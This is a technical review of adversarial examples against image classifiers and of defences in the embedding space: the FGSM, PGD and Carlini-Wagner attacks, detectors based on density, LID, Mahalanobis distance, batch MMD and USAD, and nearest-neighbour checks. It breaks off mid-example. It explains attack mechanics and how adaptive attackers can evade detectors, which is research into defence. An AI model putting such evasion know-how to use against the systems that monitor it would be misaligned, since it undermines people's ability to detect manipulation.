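# Detecting and mitigating adversarial examples in the embedding space of neural networks

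## Embeddings, adversarial examples and the main views on defence

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a neural network give a wrong answer. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They made barely visible changes to photographs, and AlexNet, a leading image classifier of the time, labelled the results as ostriches. They found such a change for every image on every network they tried. Most later research has also studied images, but speech recognition systems, malware filters and language models have the same weakness.

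A neural network computes a series of intermediate vectors between its input and its answer, and each of these vectors is an embedding. An adversarial change that is tiny in pixels usually moves the embedding a long way, and a family of defences tries to use this. Some are detectors, which label an input clean or adversarial so that the system can reject the adversarial ones. Others try to mitigate the attack by getting the network to answer correctly, or less wrongly, on an adversarial input.

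### The encoder and its embedding

An image classifier can be split into an encoder h and a classification head g. The encoder turns an image x, given as a list of pixel values, into another list of numbers h(x), called the embedding. The head turns the embedding into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The whole classifier is f(x) = g(h(x)). The head is usually linear, as in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020). The scores are then Wh(x) + b, where each row of the matrix W holds the weights for one class and b is a list of constants. One can also cut the network at an earlier layer, in which case h is everything up to the cut and g is everything after it. The embedding is also called a representation, feature vector or latent vector.

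A single number in an embedding may not mean much on its own. Szegedy and colleagues compared the images that most activate one unit of a layer with the images that score highest along a random direction in the same layer, and found that the images in the second group were as similar to each other as those in the first. The information seems to be in the space as a whole, which is a reason to work with distances and directions in it.

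Training tends to push inputs of the same class close together in this space. A linear head can only draw flat boundaries, so the encoder has to separate the classes. Even after the network classifies every training image correctly, the training loss (the number that training tries to reduce) can keep falling if the embeddings move further from the boundaries. Papyan and colleagues trained three types of network on seven datasets well past that point, measured the last layer, and found a pattern they named neural collapse. The spread within each class shrank towards zero, the class averages moved towards equal distances and equal angles from one another, and the head came closer to always picking the class with the nearest average.

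A defence depends on the ratio of the variance within a class to the distance between class averages, and *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning* (2021) describes neural collapse as this ratio becoming small. *Perturbation Analysis of Neural Collapse* (2022) observes that the deepest layers of real networks usually cluster more tightly than intermediate ones without collapsing exactly. The original measurements of neural collapse also concern training images, so they support a weaker claim about new ones.

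### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

Let y be the correct label of x. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers, defines a change δ as a successful adversarial perturbation if f gives x + δ a label other than y and δ belongs to a set of allowed changes. This set is nearly always a ball containing every δ whose size is at most ε. Interpreting ε, the perturbation budget, requires knowing which distance is used to measure the size of δ.

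*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) sets out the three usual distances for measuring changes to an image. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little. L∞ is the largest change to any one value, so a limit on it restricts how much each pixel can change but not how many pixels change. The standard L∞ limit for CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, is 8/255. Pixel values run from 0 to 255, so this allows eight steps up or down, about 3% of the range. For ImageNet, a much larger collection with 1,000 classes, the usual limit is 4/255.

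These distances are a substitute for checking that a person would still give the altered image the same label, which is harder to express mathematically. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example more directly. It treats the human annotator as a second classifier, also with a feature-extraction part and a classification part, and requires the original and altered images to lie close together in the human's feature space. Nobody has a formula for that space, so researchers use pixel distances instead. Croce and colleagues accordingly call resistance to small pixel changes necessary but not sufficient for robustness.

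### The basic attacks

The three standard attacks are white-box attacks, meaning that the attacker knows the classifier's weights. The attacker can use the weights to compute a gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each pixel's value.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes a single step, moving every pixel by the full budget ε in the direction that raises the loss: x′ = x + ε·sign(∇L), where ∇L is the gradient of the loss at x. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced it in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, using a picture of a panda that became the field's stock illustration. Each pixel changed by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image can record, but the classifier went from 57.7% confident in "panda" to 99.3% confident in "gibbon", according to the figures reproduced in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*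 (2025).

Projected gradient descent (PGD) usually starts from a random point near x and repeats smaller steps of the same kind, moving the image back inside the budget whenever a step takes it outside. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses hardly varied. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better, and PGD became the default test.

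The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change to an input that produces the wrong label. It minimises ‖δ‖² + c·ℓ(x + δ), where δ is the change to the input x and ℓ falls as the score of the attacker's chosen class rises relative to the others. The constant c sets the trade-off between keeping the change small and changing the label, and the attack searches for a suitable value. Carlini and Wagner built it to test defensive distillation, a training method that had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, and their attacks succeeded on every image.

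Because of that episode, evaluators now run several attacks in a row. The usual set, AutoAttack, combines two forms of PGD with an attack that minimises the size of the change and another that needs no gradients.

### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a change as small as 3% per pixel matters. Their argument needs only one linear unit, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results.

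A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, so 3,072 inputs. Suppose a unit's weights all have size 0.01, some positive and some negative, and an attacker may change each input by 8/255, or about 0.0314. If the attacker matches the sign of each change to the sign of its weight, the effects add up and the unit's output moves by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96. If the signs are random, most of the effects cancel and the output typically moves by √3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.017. Matching the signs therefore moves the output √3,072, or roughly 55, times as far. This factor grows with the size of the image and is about 388 for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

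Experiments confirm that adversarial changes reduce accuracy more than random ones. Szegedy and colleagues added random noise to handwritten digits until people could hardly read them, and a network still classified 51% correctly. Adversarial changes about one sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tested a purely linear model that distinguished 3s from 7s. FGSM, with a budget of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1, raised its error rate from 1.6% to 99%.

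The argument is safer for one unit than for a whole network. Many modern networks are linear only in pieces, and *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that an image and its FGSM version generally lie in different pieces. The path between them also crosses more boundaries between pieces than a path in a random direction. So a deep network under attack does not behave like one weighted sum, even though small changes first accumulate in the sums inside it.

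How much an attack appears to disturb the deeper layers of a network depends partly on how the disturbance is measured. In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018) compared the internal activations of clean and attacked photographs and saw strong activity in irrelevant regions. They describe the disturbance as growing from layer to layer, but concede that this is easy to see and hard to quantify. *Propagated Perturbation of Adversarial Attack for well-known CNNs* (2019) tried to quantify it. Measured by an averaged distance, the disturbance stayed small through the convolutional layers and jumped in the last, fully connected one, but a cosine measure, which compares directions, gave the reverse pattern. Anyone who builds a defence on the claim that the embedding moves a long way therefore has to choose a particular layer and distance measure.

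### What the attacker knows

Once a detector stands beside the classifier, an attacker may know about one and not the other. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, distinguish three levels of knowledge about the detector:

- A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that a detector is in place and simply attacks the classifier.
- A limited-knowledge attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how its designers trained it, but has neither the trained detector nor the exact training data.
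- A perfect-knowledge attacker has the detector's parameters too, and can search for an input that fools the classifier and the detector together.

An attacker with limited knowledge of a detector can train a substitute and create adversarial examples that fool it. These may well fool the original detector too, since adversarial examples made for one network often fool another, even one trained on different data. Any attack designed with knowledge of the defence it targets is called an adaptive attack.

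An attacker described as "white-box" may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the detector. In *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021) therefore distinguish knowledge of the classifier (white, grey or black box) from knowledge of the detector. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) reports that even simple detectors catch nearly all AutoAttack examples at 8/255. AutoAttack has full access to the classifier's weights but does not try to evade detectors. The result is therefore encouraging for defence against zero-knowledge attackers, but it is little evidence of how well the detectors would work against attackers who know about them.

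### Measures of success

The main measure for a classifier is robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that it gets right under every change within the budget. Computing this exactly is intractable in general, so researchers report the share that the classifier still gets right under the strongest attack they tried. Croce and colleagues stress that this figure is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

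Mądry and colleagues reached 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 in 2017 by training on adversarial examples, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The most robust model that Bunzel (2026) lists in *VanillaBench* reaches 75.28% under attack and 93.6% on clean images. It still misclassifies about a quarter of the test images under attack, including some it gets wrong without an attack. Bunzel also found that robust CIFAR-10 models were on average 7.59 percentage points less accurate on clean images than normally trained networks of the same or similar design.

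Researchers evaluate a detector by its detection rate, which is the share of adversarial inputs it flags, and its false positive rate, which is the share of clean inputs it wrongly flags. Most detectors produce a suspicion score, and the operator chooses the threshold above which an input counts as adversarial. Lowering the threshold raises both rates. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the probability that a random adversarial input gets a more suspicious score than a random clean one. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 means the scores separate the two groups perfectly.

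None of these detector measures reflects how rare attacks are. Suppose a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks, and its detector has a 90% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. It flags 900 attacks and 49,950 of the 999,000 clean inputs, so just under 1.8% of its 50,850 alarms are real. Such a detector would normally still have a respectable AUROC, above 0.92, despite all the false alarms.

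Catching every attack would raise the share of real alarms only to about 2%. For half the alarms to be real with the detection rate unchanged, the false positive rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.09%.

Axelsson (1999) made this point about software that monitors computer networks for break-ins, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*. With two intrusions a day in a million log records, even a system that detected every intrusion would need a false positive rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. Axelsson expected that staff would soon learn to ignore the alarms if a smaller share were genuine. The frequency of attacks on image classifiers is unknown and will differ between systems, but a 5% false positive rate produces many false alarms wherever most users are honest.

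### Four views on defence

One view is that an attack leaves the embedding in an unusual place or pattern, which a test on the embedding can detect. Another is that it is better to train the encoder so that no change within the budget can move the embedding far. A third view, close to that of Xie and colleagues, is that some disturbance will get through and the network should correct the embedding at test time, before the head turns it into a label. Carlini and Wagner doubt that detection is an easier defence, because an attacker who knows about the detector can try to fool both it and the classifier.

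## The case for detecting attacks by distance and density

Most random settings of an image's pixels look like static, and only a tiny fraction look like photographs. Many researchers therefore think of natural images as lying on or near a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels, with a separate region for each class. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017) base their case for detection on this idea in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*. Moving along the surface changes what an image shows and can change its true label. An adversarial change leaves the true label alone, so they assume that it pushes the image off the surface. If they are right, a defender can detect attacks by knowing where clean inputs lie and measuring how far a new input is from them, without knowing how the attacks work.

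Suppose an attack makes a network label a photograph of a cat "dog". Feinman and colleagues distinguish three places where the result could lie:

- far from all the real dogs
- close to the dogs and well past the boundary between the classes, in a pocket that no real image occupies
- close to the boundary, with both cats and dogs nearby

A distance measure should easily detect an image far from the dogs but may miss one close to them, which is why Feinman and colleagues did not rely on distance alone.

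### Kernel density in the last hidden layer

Feinman and colleagues measure density in the last hidden layer, where they expect training to have unwrapped the curved surfaces into simpler shapes. For an image x that the network labels t, the score is

K(x) = Σᵢ exp(−‖h(x) − h(xᵢ)‖² / σ²),

where h is the encoder and the sum runs over the training images xᵢ of class t. A training image whose embedding is at distance σ from h(x) adds 0.37 to the score, one at 2σ adds about 0.02, and one at 3σ adds about 0.0001. K(x) is therefore a rough count of the training images of class t that lie within a distance of about σ, and a low count is suspicious. Because the comparison is with the class that the network chose, a cat labelled "dog" has to resemble the training dogs to pass.

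If the constant σ, called the bandwidth, is too small, the density has gaps between the training points, and clean images fall into them. If σ is too large, the density spreads into regions where there are no images.

The experiments used LeNet, a small convolutional network, for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), a slightly larger version for photographed house numbers (SVHN), and a 12-layer network for CIFAR-10. The attacks were FGSM, a Carlini-Wagner attack, a saliency-map attack that changes a few pixels by a lot, and the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats small FGSM steps. One version of BIM stopped as soon as the label changed, and another continued well past that point. On MNIST, between 90.5% and 98.5% of the adversarial images had a lower density than their originals, depending on the attack. On CIFAR-10, the share ranged from 70.1% for FGSM to 98.8% for the longer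 BIM. Most adversarial images also had a lower density than copies with an equal amount of random noise, so the size of the change alone does not explain the effect.

Feinman and colleagues added a measure of uncertainty to catch attacks that land close to the wrong class. They ran each image through the network 50 times, switching off a random half of the units in some layers each time, and recorded how much the outputs varied. A logistic regression on density and uncertainty distinguished adversarial images from both clean and noisy ones with an AUROC of 0.926 on MNIST, 0.902 on SVHN and 0.855 on CIFAR-10.

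Density contributed less to this than the combined figures might suggest. *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2018) reports that density alone, tested on CIFAR-10, had an AUROC of 0.91 for Carlini-Wagner attacks but only 0.65 for FGSM and 0.68 for the version of BIM that stops at the decision boundary.

### Local intrinsic dimensionality

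Ma and colleagues think that density misses how neighbours are arranged around a point. They illustrate this with a normal and an adversarial point, each with 50 nearby neighbours. Both points have an average neighbour distance of 0.19 and a kernel density of 0.92, so neither measure can distinguish them. The points differ in how quickly the number of neighbours grows with distance.

This growth rate gives a way to count dimensions. Doubling the radius of a disc multiplies its area by four, and doubling the radius of a ball multiplies its volume by eight. In m dimensions the factor is 2ᵐ, so m can be worked out from the growth. Local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) applies the same reasoning to data, with the number of data points in place of volume. Ma and colleagues estimate it from the distances r₁ to rₖ between a point and its k nearest neighbours:

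LID(x) = −[ (1/k) Σᵢ ln(rᵢ / rₖ) ]⁻¹.

If a point's four nearest neighbours (k = 4) are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing by the largest distance gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, whose logarithms are −1.39, −0.69, −0.29 and 0. Their average is −0.59, so the LID is 1/0.59, or about 1.7. If the distances are 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4, the logarithms average −0.08 and the LID is about 12.5. The farthest neighbour is at distance 4 in both cases, but in the high-LID case the point is surrounded by an empty gap, with all four neighbours at almost the same distance beyond it. Multiplying all the distances by ten would not change either LID, because the LID depends only on their ratios.

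Ma and colleagues give two reasons to expect a high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) around adversarial examples. Most attacks can change every pixel, so they can use every dimension of the input space, not only the few along which natural images vary. An adversarial example is also likely to have neighbours from several classes, which together span more dimensions than the images of any one class.

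The detector computes an LID for every layer of the network. To save time, it looks for an image's 20 or 30 nearest neighbours in a random batch of 100 clean training images. A logistic regression, trained on clean, noisy and adversarial images, then combines the values from all the layers. In the CIFAR-10 network, the LID began to separate adversarial images only in the fully connected layers near the end, and most clearly at the final output.

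With a separate detector for each attack, Ma and colleagues obtained these AUROC values on a 12-layer CIFAR-10 network:

| Attack | Kernel density | LID |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| BIM, stopping at the boundary | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| BIM, continuing past it | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Saliency map | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.91 | 0.99 |

LID also scored higher than density on every attack Ma and colleagues tried on MNIST and SVHN. A defender rarely knows which attack to expect, so the researchers trained another CIFAR-10 detector on FGSM alone. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.93 on the other four attacks. The uncertainty measure did far worse in this test, with an AUROC of 0.03 on the longer BIM. That is much worse than guessing, because the attack pushes images so far past the boundary that the network's outputs vary less than they do on clean images. Ma and colleagues ran all these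 attacks with default settings and called their detector a proof of concept.

### Mahalanobis distance and the combination of layers

These detectors compute kernel density and LID with Euclidean distance, which weights all directions in the embedding space equally. Clean embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others, so a step that is common in one direction can be very unusual in another, even if its length is the same.

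Suppose an embedding consists of two numbers that vary independently around a mean of (0,0), with variances 4 and 0.25. The points (2,0) and (0,2) are both a Euclidean distance of 2 from the mean. The standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so (2,0) is one standard deviation from the mean and (0,2) is four. The squared Mahalanobis distance divides each squared difference by the variance in its direction, which gives 2²/4 = 1 for (2,0) and 2²/0.25 = 16 for (0,2).

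Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, turned this distance into a detector that needs no retraining of the classifier. They compute the average embedding μ_c of each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how training embeddings vary around their own class averages. All classes share the same Σ. The score of an input is

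M(x) = −min_c (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c),

or minus the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class average. A very negative score is suspicious.

Lee and colleagues justify the shared covariance algebraically. Suppose the embeddings of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, with the same covariance for every class. We can compare the probabilities of two classes by subtracting the logarithms of their densities. The squared terms in h(x) are the same for both classes and cancel, which leaves a linear function of h(x). A standard linear head has the same form, so they reason that the embeddings of a trained classifier might follow such distributions.

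The algebra does not prove that each class's embeddings are Gaussian, since a linear head can also work well on embeddings with other distributions. To check this, Lee and colleagues assigned each CIFAR-10 test image to the class whose average embedding was nearest by Mahalanobis distance. This classified 94.1% of the images correctly, against 93.6% for the ResNet's own head. The fit was looser on ImageNet, where the distance method scored 63.3% against 68.7% for an 18-layer ResNet.

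The full detector has two further steps. Before measuring the distance, it moves the image slightly in the direction that brings its embedding closer to the nearest class average. This is an FGSM step in reverse, and it helped separate normal from abnormal inputs in the paper's tests. The detector also computes a score M_ℓ at the end of each block ℓ of layers, because earlier layers often separated abnormal inputs better than the last one. The final score is Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ, a weighted sum of the blocks' scores, and a logistic regression learns the weights α_ℓ from examples of clean, noisy and adversarial images.

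Lee and colleagues tested a 34-layer ResNet and a 100-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-10, SVHN and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs. They used a tenth of the test images to train the detectors and the rest to evaluate them. The attacks were FGSM, BIM, Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, which looks for the nearest class boundary. The table below gives the AUROC values for the ResNet on CIFAR-10. In the last column, FGSM was the only attack used to train the detector.

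| Attack | Density and confidence | LID | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis, trained on FGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.812 | 0.997 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| BIM | 0.823 | 0.963 | 0.996 | 0.989 |
| DeepFool | 0.811 | 0.885 | 0.916 | 0.781 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.559 | 0.822 | 0.958 | 0.939 |

The largest gain over LID was on Carlini-Wagner attacks, where the score rose from 0.822 to 0.958. AUROC is the safer interpretation of these numbers, because the results table and the text beside it report them that way. The paper's introduction describes almost the same numbers, 82.9% and 95.8%, as the share of attacks detected when the detector accepts 95% of clean inputs, but no table supports that description.

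Mahalanobis distance also did better than LID in most of the other tests, though LID was slightly ahead for DeepFool on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet. DeepFool was also the attack on which the Mahalanobis detector's performance dropped most when it was trained only on FGSM. DeepFool's images were harder to detect than the Carlini-Wagner attack's, even though their largest pixel change was on average more than four times as big, so the size of the changes does not explain the difficulty. DeepFool may produce more of the cases that worried Feinman and colleagues, in which the altered image ends up close to the boundary with both classes nearby.

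The same kind of detector can score very differently in two studies. LID had an AUROC of 0.99 for Carlini-Wagner attacks on the 12-layer CIFAR-10 network of Ma and colleagues, which classified about 85% of clean images correctly. On the more accurate ResNet, its AUROC was 0.82. The two studies used different networks and different attack settings, so it is unclear which difference caused the drop.

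### Why Mahalanobis distance works

The Mahalanobis detector seems to work for a different reason from the one Lee and colleagues gave. Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, doubted the assumption that all classes have the same covariance. A linear head compares directions, so the embeddings of each class tend to stretch outwards from the origin along that class's direction, which gives the classes different covariances.

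To find out where the signal comes from, they split the distance into parts. Principal component analysis finds the direction in which the embeddings vary most, then the direction at right angles to it in which they vary most, and so on. If yᵢ is the position of an embedding along the i-th direction, relative to the mean, and λᵢ is the variance of the training embeddings in that direction, the squared Mahalanobis distance is

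y₁²/λ₁ + y₂²/λ₂ + … + y_N²/λ_N.

Directions with a small variance have a small λᵢ, so even a slight movement along them adds a lot to the distance.

Kamoi and Kobayashi then took the 512-number embeddings of a CIFAR-10 ResNet and trained a simple classifier on the nine directions with the most variance. It was 94.1% accurate, the same as with all 512 directions. A classifier trained on the other 503 was only 20.5% accurate. This fits neural collapse, in which the embeddings of images cluster tightly around their class averages, since ten class averages differ from one another in at most nine dimensions.

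The detector, by contrast, gets most of its signal from directions that the classifier hardly uses. In a test that separated CIFAR-10 images from house numbers, without the extra steps of Lee and colleagues, the full Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.939, compared with 0.881 for the nine main directions alone and 0.941 for the other 503 alone. House numbers are unfamiliar inputs, not adversarial ones, but the embeddings of FGSM images also had an unusually large spread in the low-variance directions.

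Kamoi and Kobayashi also tried a version that ignores the classes and measures the distance to one overall average. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet, it detected all four attacks almost as well as the original. For Carlini-Wagner, its AUROC was 0.958, compared with 0.959 for the original. Ignoring the classes did hurt detection in some cases, such as DeepFool on the CIFAR-100 ResNet, where the AUROC fell from 0.853 to 0.735.

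This explanation partly supports the view that attacks leave embeddings in unusual places. An attacker who wants only to change the label has no reason to keep the embedding normal in directions that barely affect the label, and the detector picks up the resulting disturbance. But an attacker who knows about the detector may try to control those directions to avoid detection.

### Tests on whole batches of inputs

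A single embedding may be only slightly unusual, but fifty that are unusual in the same way are stronger evidence of an attack. A two-sample test compares a set of known clean inputs with a batch of new ones and estimates whether both came from the same distribution.

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argue that a large enough set of adversarial examples must fail a statistical test of whether it has the same distribution as the training data, because otherwise the classifier would label the examples correctly. This argument doesn't establish how many examples the test would need, since two distributions can differ by very little.

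Their test uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It starts with a kernel k, a function that gives a high value to similar inputs and a low value to dissimilar ones. If x and x′ are clean inputs and y and y′ are new ones, then

MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 × average k(x,y).

If the average similarity is 0.6 within each group but 0.5 between the groups, MMD² is 0.6 + 0.6 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.2. If both groups come from the same distribution, MMD² should be close to zero.

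Some difference will arise by chance, so the test needs a threshold. A permutation test is a common way to set one. It pools the two groups, splits them at random many times and calculates MMD² for each split. The batch is flagged if its real MMD² is above 95% of the values from the random splits. If the whole batch is clean, the real split is no different from a random one, so the false positive rate is at most about 5%.

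Grosse and colleagues applied MMD to the inputs rather than to embeddings. They used MNIST digits, features of Android apps for malware detection, and medical measurements for detecting breast cancer. Fifty adversarial inputs were usually enough for the test to flag the batch in all 200 trials. Some attacks needed only 10 inputs, and one needed 100. An attack on decision trees that changed about one pixel per digit went undetected even with 500 inputs.

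Carlini and Wagner later found that the test failed on CIFAR-10. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with six attacks in *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* and saw the same failure, but they attributed it to how earlier researchers had applied the test. The earlier kernel compared raw pixels and gave equal weight to all regions of the input space, including those where clean and adversarial images do not differ. The earlier researchers also had not tuned the kernel's bandwidth to make the test sensitive.

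The third problem is that the shuffling method assumes inputs are independent. An attacker may make several adversarial versions of one photograph, and because these depend on one another, the false positive rate can rise well above 5%.

Gao and colleagues moved batch testing into the embedding space with a test called SAMMD. They replaced the pixel kernel with one that uses the classifier's embeddings, and tuned it for sensitivity. They also replaced the shuffling with a resampling method that allows for dependence between inputs.

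### USAD

SAMMD still needs fairly large batches. In *USAD*, Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026) tested it on a CIFAR-10 ResNet with PGD attacks at 4/255, and it flagged 83% of batches that contained 50 adversarial images but only 29% of those that contained 10. They think the problem is what MMD measures, since it is most sensitive to a shift in a batch's average position after the kernel has mapped the embeddings into another space. In their measurements, adversarial and clean batches differed clearly in how widely their embeddings were spread, but their MMD values overlapped considerably.

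USAD (Uncertainty-aware Statistical Adversarial Detection) therefore replaces MMD with two other measures. One of them, variance discrepancy (VD), compares the spread of the two groups. A Gaussian kernel measures the similarity between embeddings and gives 1 when it compares an embedding with itself, so a group's spread is 1 minus the average similarity between its members. VD is the squared difference between the two spreads. If the average similarity is 0.6 among clean inputs and 0.4 among new ones, the spreads are 0.4 and 0.6, and VD is 0.04.

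Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) tests how stable the embeddings are. It adds random noise to each image several times and summarizes the embedding's movements in a covariance matrix. It then compares the matrices of the clean group with those of the new group using the MMD formula. The reasoning is that many adversarial examples lie close to a class boundary, where a little noise should disturb the embedding more.

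USAD puts VD and PCD into a vector T and computes TᵀΣ⁻¹T, where Σ now describes how the two measures vary between clean batches. This has the same form as a squared Mahalanobis distance, so a measure that fluctuates a lot on clean data gets less weight. A permutation test then sets the threshold.

With batches of only 10 adversarial images, USAD flagged essentially all of them in the same PGD test. The best of the MMD-based tests that Zhou and colleagues compared it with flagged 75%. They then mixed clean images into batches of 50, which is closer to what a deployed system would receive, and measured the share of batches that each test flagged:

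| Clean images in the batch | SAMMD | VD alone | USAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| 40% | 34% | 100% | 100% |
| 60% | 20% | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 5% | 78% | 35% |
| 100% (false alarms) | 4% | 6% | 4% |

VD alone did better than the full method, which adds PCD, when attacks were a small part of the batch. Zhou and colleagues keep both because an adaptive attack can suppress the difference in spread more easily than the difference in stability.

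### Single inputs, harmless changes and rare attacks

A batch alarm does not identify which inputs are adversarial. Grosse and colleagues compare it to a system that detects that an intrusion has occurred without finding the specific intrusion, and accept that this will not be enough for some security-critical uses. Zhou and colleagues show how to divide VD and PCD into contributions from each input, so that a defender can inspect the inputs with the largest contributions first. The limit on false alarms still applies only to the batch. They suggest using a detector for single inputs, such as LID, once a batch has triggered the alarm.

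An alarm also does not necessarily mean that there was an attack. The test responds to any difference in distribution that its measures can detect, so a new camera or a change in the weather might trigger it. Zhou and colleagues tested one harmless change of this kind and found that VD and PCD still separated the changed clean batches from adversarial ones. The false alarm limit still depends on a clean reference set that matches the inputs the system receives. It also requires clean inputs to be independent of one another, which a series of similar photographs from one user would not be.

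Rare attacks are even harder to detect. In the earlier example, a system receives a million inputs, of which 1,000 are attacks. Suppose it tests them in 20,000 batches of 50. If the attacks arrive at random times, nearly every affected batch contains just one, or 2% of the batch. USAD caught only 35% of batches in which a fifth of the images were adversarial, so it would miss most of these. If the attacks arrive together and fill 20 batches, USAD would probably flag all 20, but a 5% false positive rate would add about 1,000 false alarms from the clean batches. The operator could set a stricter limit on false alarms, but detection would then require larger batches or more concentrated attacks.

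## The case for detecting attacks by disagreement between neighbours and layers

An adversarial photograph of a cat still looks like a cat, and its pixels have hardly changed. If a network labels it "dog", its embedding must have moved from the cats to the dogs somewhere between the first layer and the last. Papernot and McDaniel (2018) use this to make a second argument for detection in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*. Earlier layers may still place the image among cats, so a defender can look for inputs whose label conflicts with their embeddings at some layers or with the classes of their nearest training images. Distance and density scores measure how unusual an embedding is, whereas these methods check whether different pieces of evidence about its class agree.

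Carrara, Falchi and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting adversarial example attacks to deep neural networks*, give two reasons why evidence of the true class should survive in hidden layers. The attacker usually aims only to change the final label, and so has no need to disguise the embedding. Hidden-layer embeddings are also useful for finding images that look alike, and an adversarial image looks like its original.

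### Nearest neighbours in one hidden layer

Carrara and colleagues took a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, called OverFeat, and recorded one hidden layer's output for every training image. For a new image x that the network labels c, they find the k training images with the nearest embeddings and compute

s(x, c) = Σᵢ wᵢ·1(cᵢ = c) / Σᵢ wᵢ,

where cᵢ is the class of the i-th neighbour and 1(cᵢ = c) equals 1 if that class is c and 0 otherwise. The weights wᵢ can all be 1, or they can favour closer neighbours.

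Suppose an image labelled "dog" has five neighbours, which from nearest to farthest are a dog, a cat, a cat, a dog and a cat. With equal weights, the score is 2/5, or 0.4. If the i-th nearest neighbour has weight 1/i, the two dogs contribute 1 + 0.25 out of a total of 2.28, and the score is 0.55. Carrara and colleagues used 1,000 neighbours and rejected images that scored below a threshold. They reasoned that a correct label need not have the highest score of any class, but should rarely have a very low one.

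The detector stores 1,024 numbers for each of about 1.3 million training images, or roughly 5 gigabytes at four bytes per number, and searches them once per input. It needs no adversarial examples for training.

Carrara and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 correctly classified photographs, one per class, and on adversarial versions made with FGSM and with the original attack of Szegedy and colleagues. A threshold that wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of the clean images caught over 40% of the FGSM images and over 50% of the others. A looser threshold caught about 80% of the attacks and wrongly flagged fewer than 10% of the clean images.

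These results depended heavily on the distance measure. At the threshold where the two error rates were equal, plain Euclidean distance gave about 70% accuracy. Keeping the 256 directions with the most variance and rescaling each to the same variance raised this to about 85%. Euclidean distance after this rescaling is a form of Mahalanobis distance, so the neighbour method benefits from the same correction as the distance scores. The attacks this method missed often involved classes that look alike, as when the network labelled a wine bottle "pop bottle".

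### Deep k-Nearest Neighbors

Papernot and McDaniel extended the search to every layer. Their method, DkNN, finds the 75 training images nearest to a new input x in each layer, then counts how many of these neighbours, across all layers, have a label other than j. This count, α(x, j), is the nonconformity of label j. A high count means that the training data offer little support for that label.

To interpret the count, DkNN compares it with those of a calibration set, a few hundred clean images with known labels that the network has not trained on. The support for label j is

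p_j(x) = the share of calibration images whose nonconformity is at least α(x, j).

DkNN predicts the class with the highest p_j, and that highest value is the prediction's credibility.

Suppose we look at five neighbours in each of a network's three layers, 15 in all, and ten calibration images have nonconformities of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4 and 7. If 14 of a clean cat image's 15 neighbours are cats, its nonconformity for "cat" is 1. Seven of the ten calibration values are at least 1, so the credibility is 0.7.

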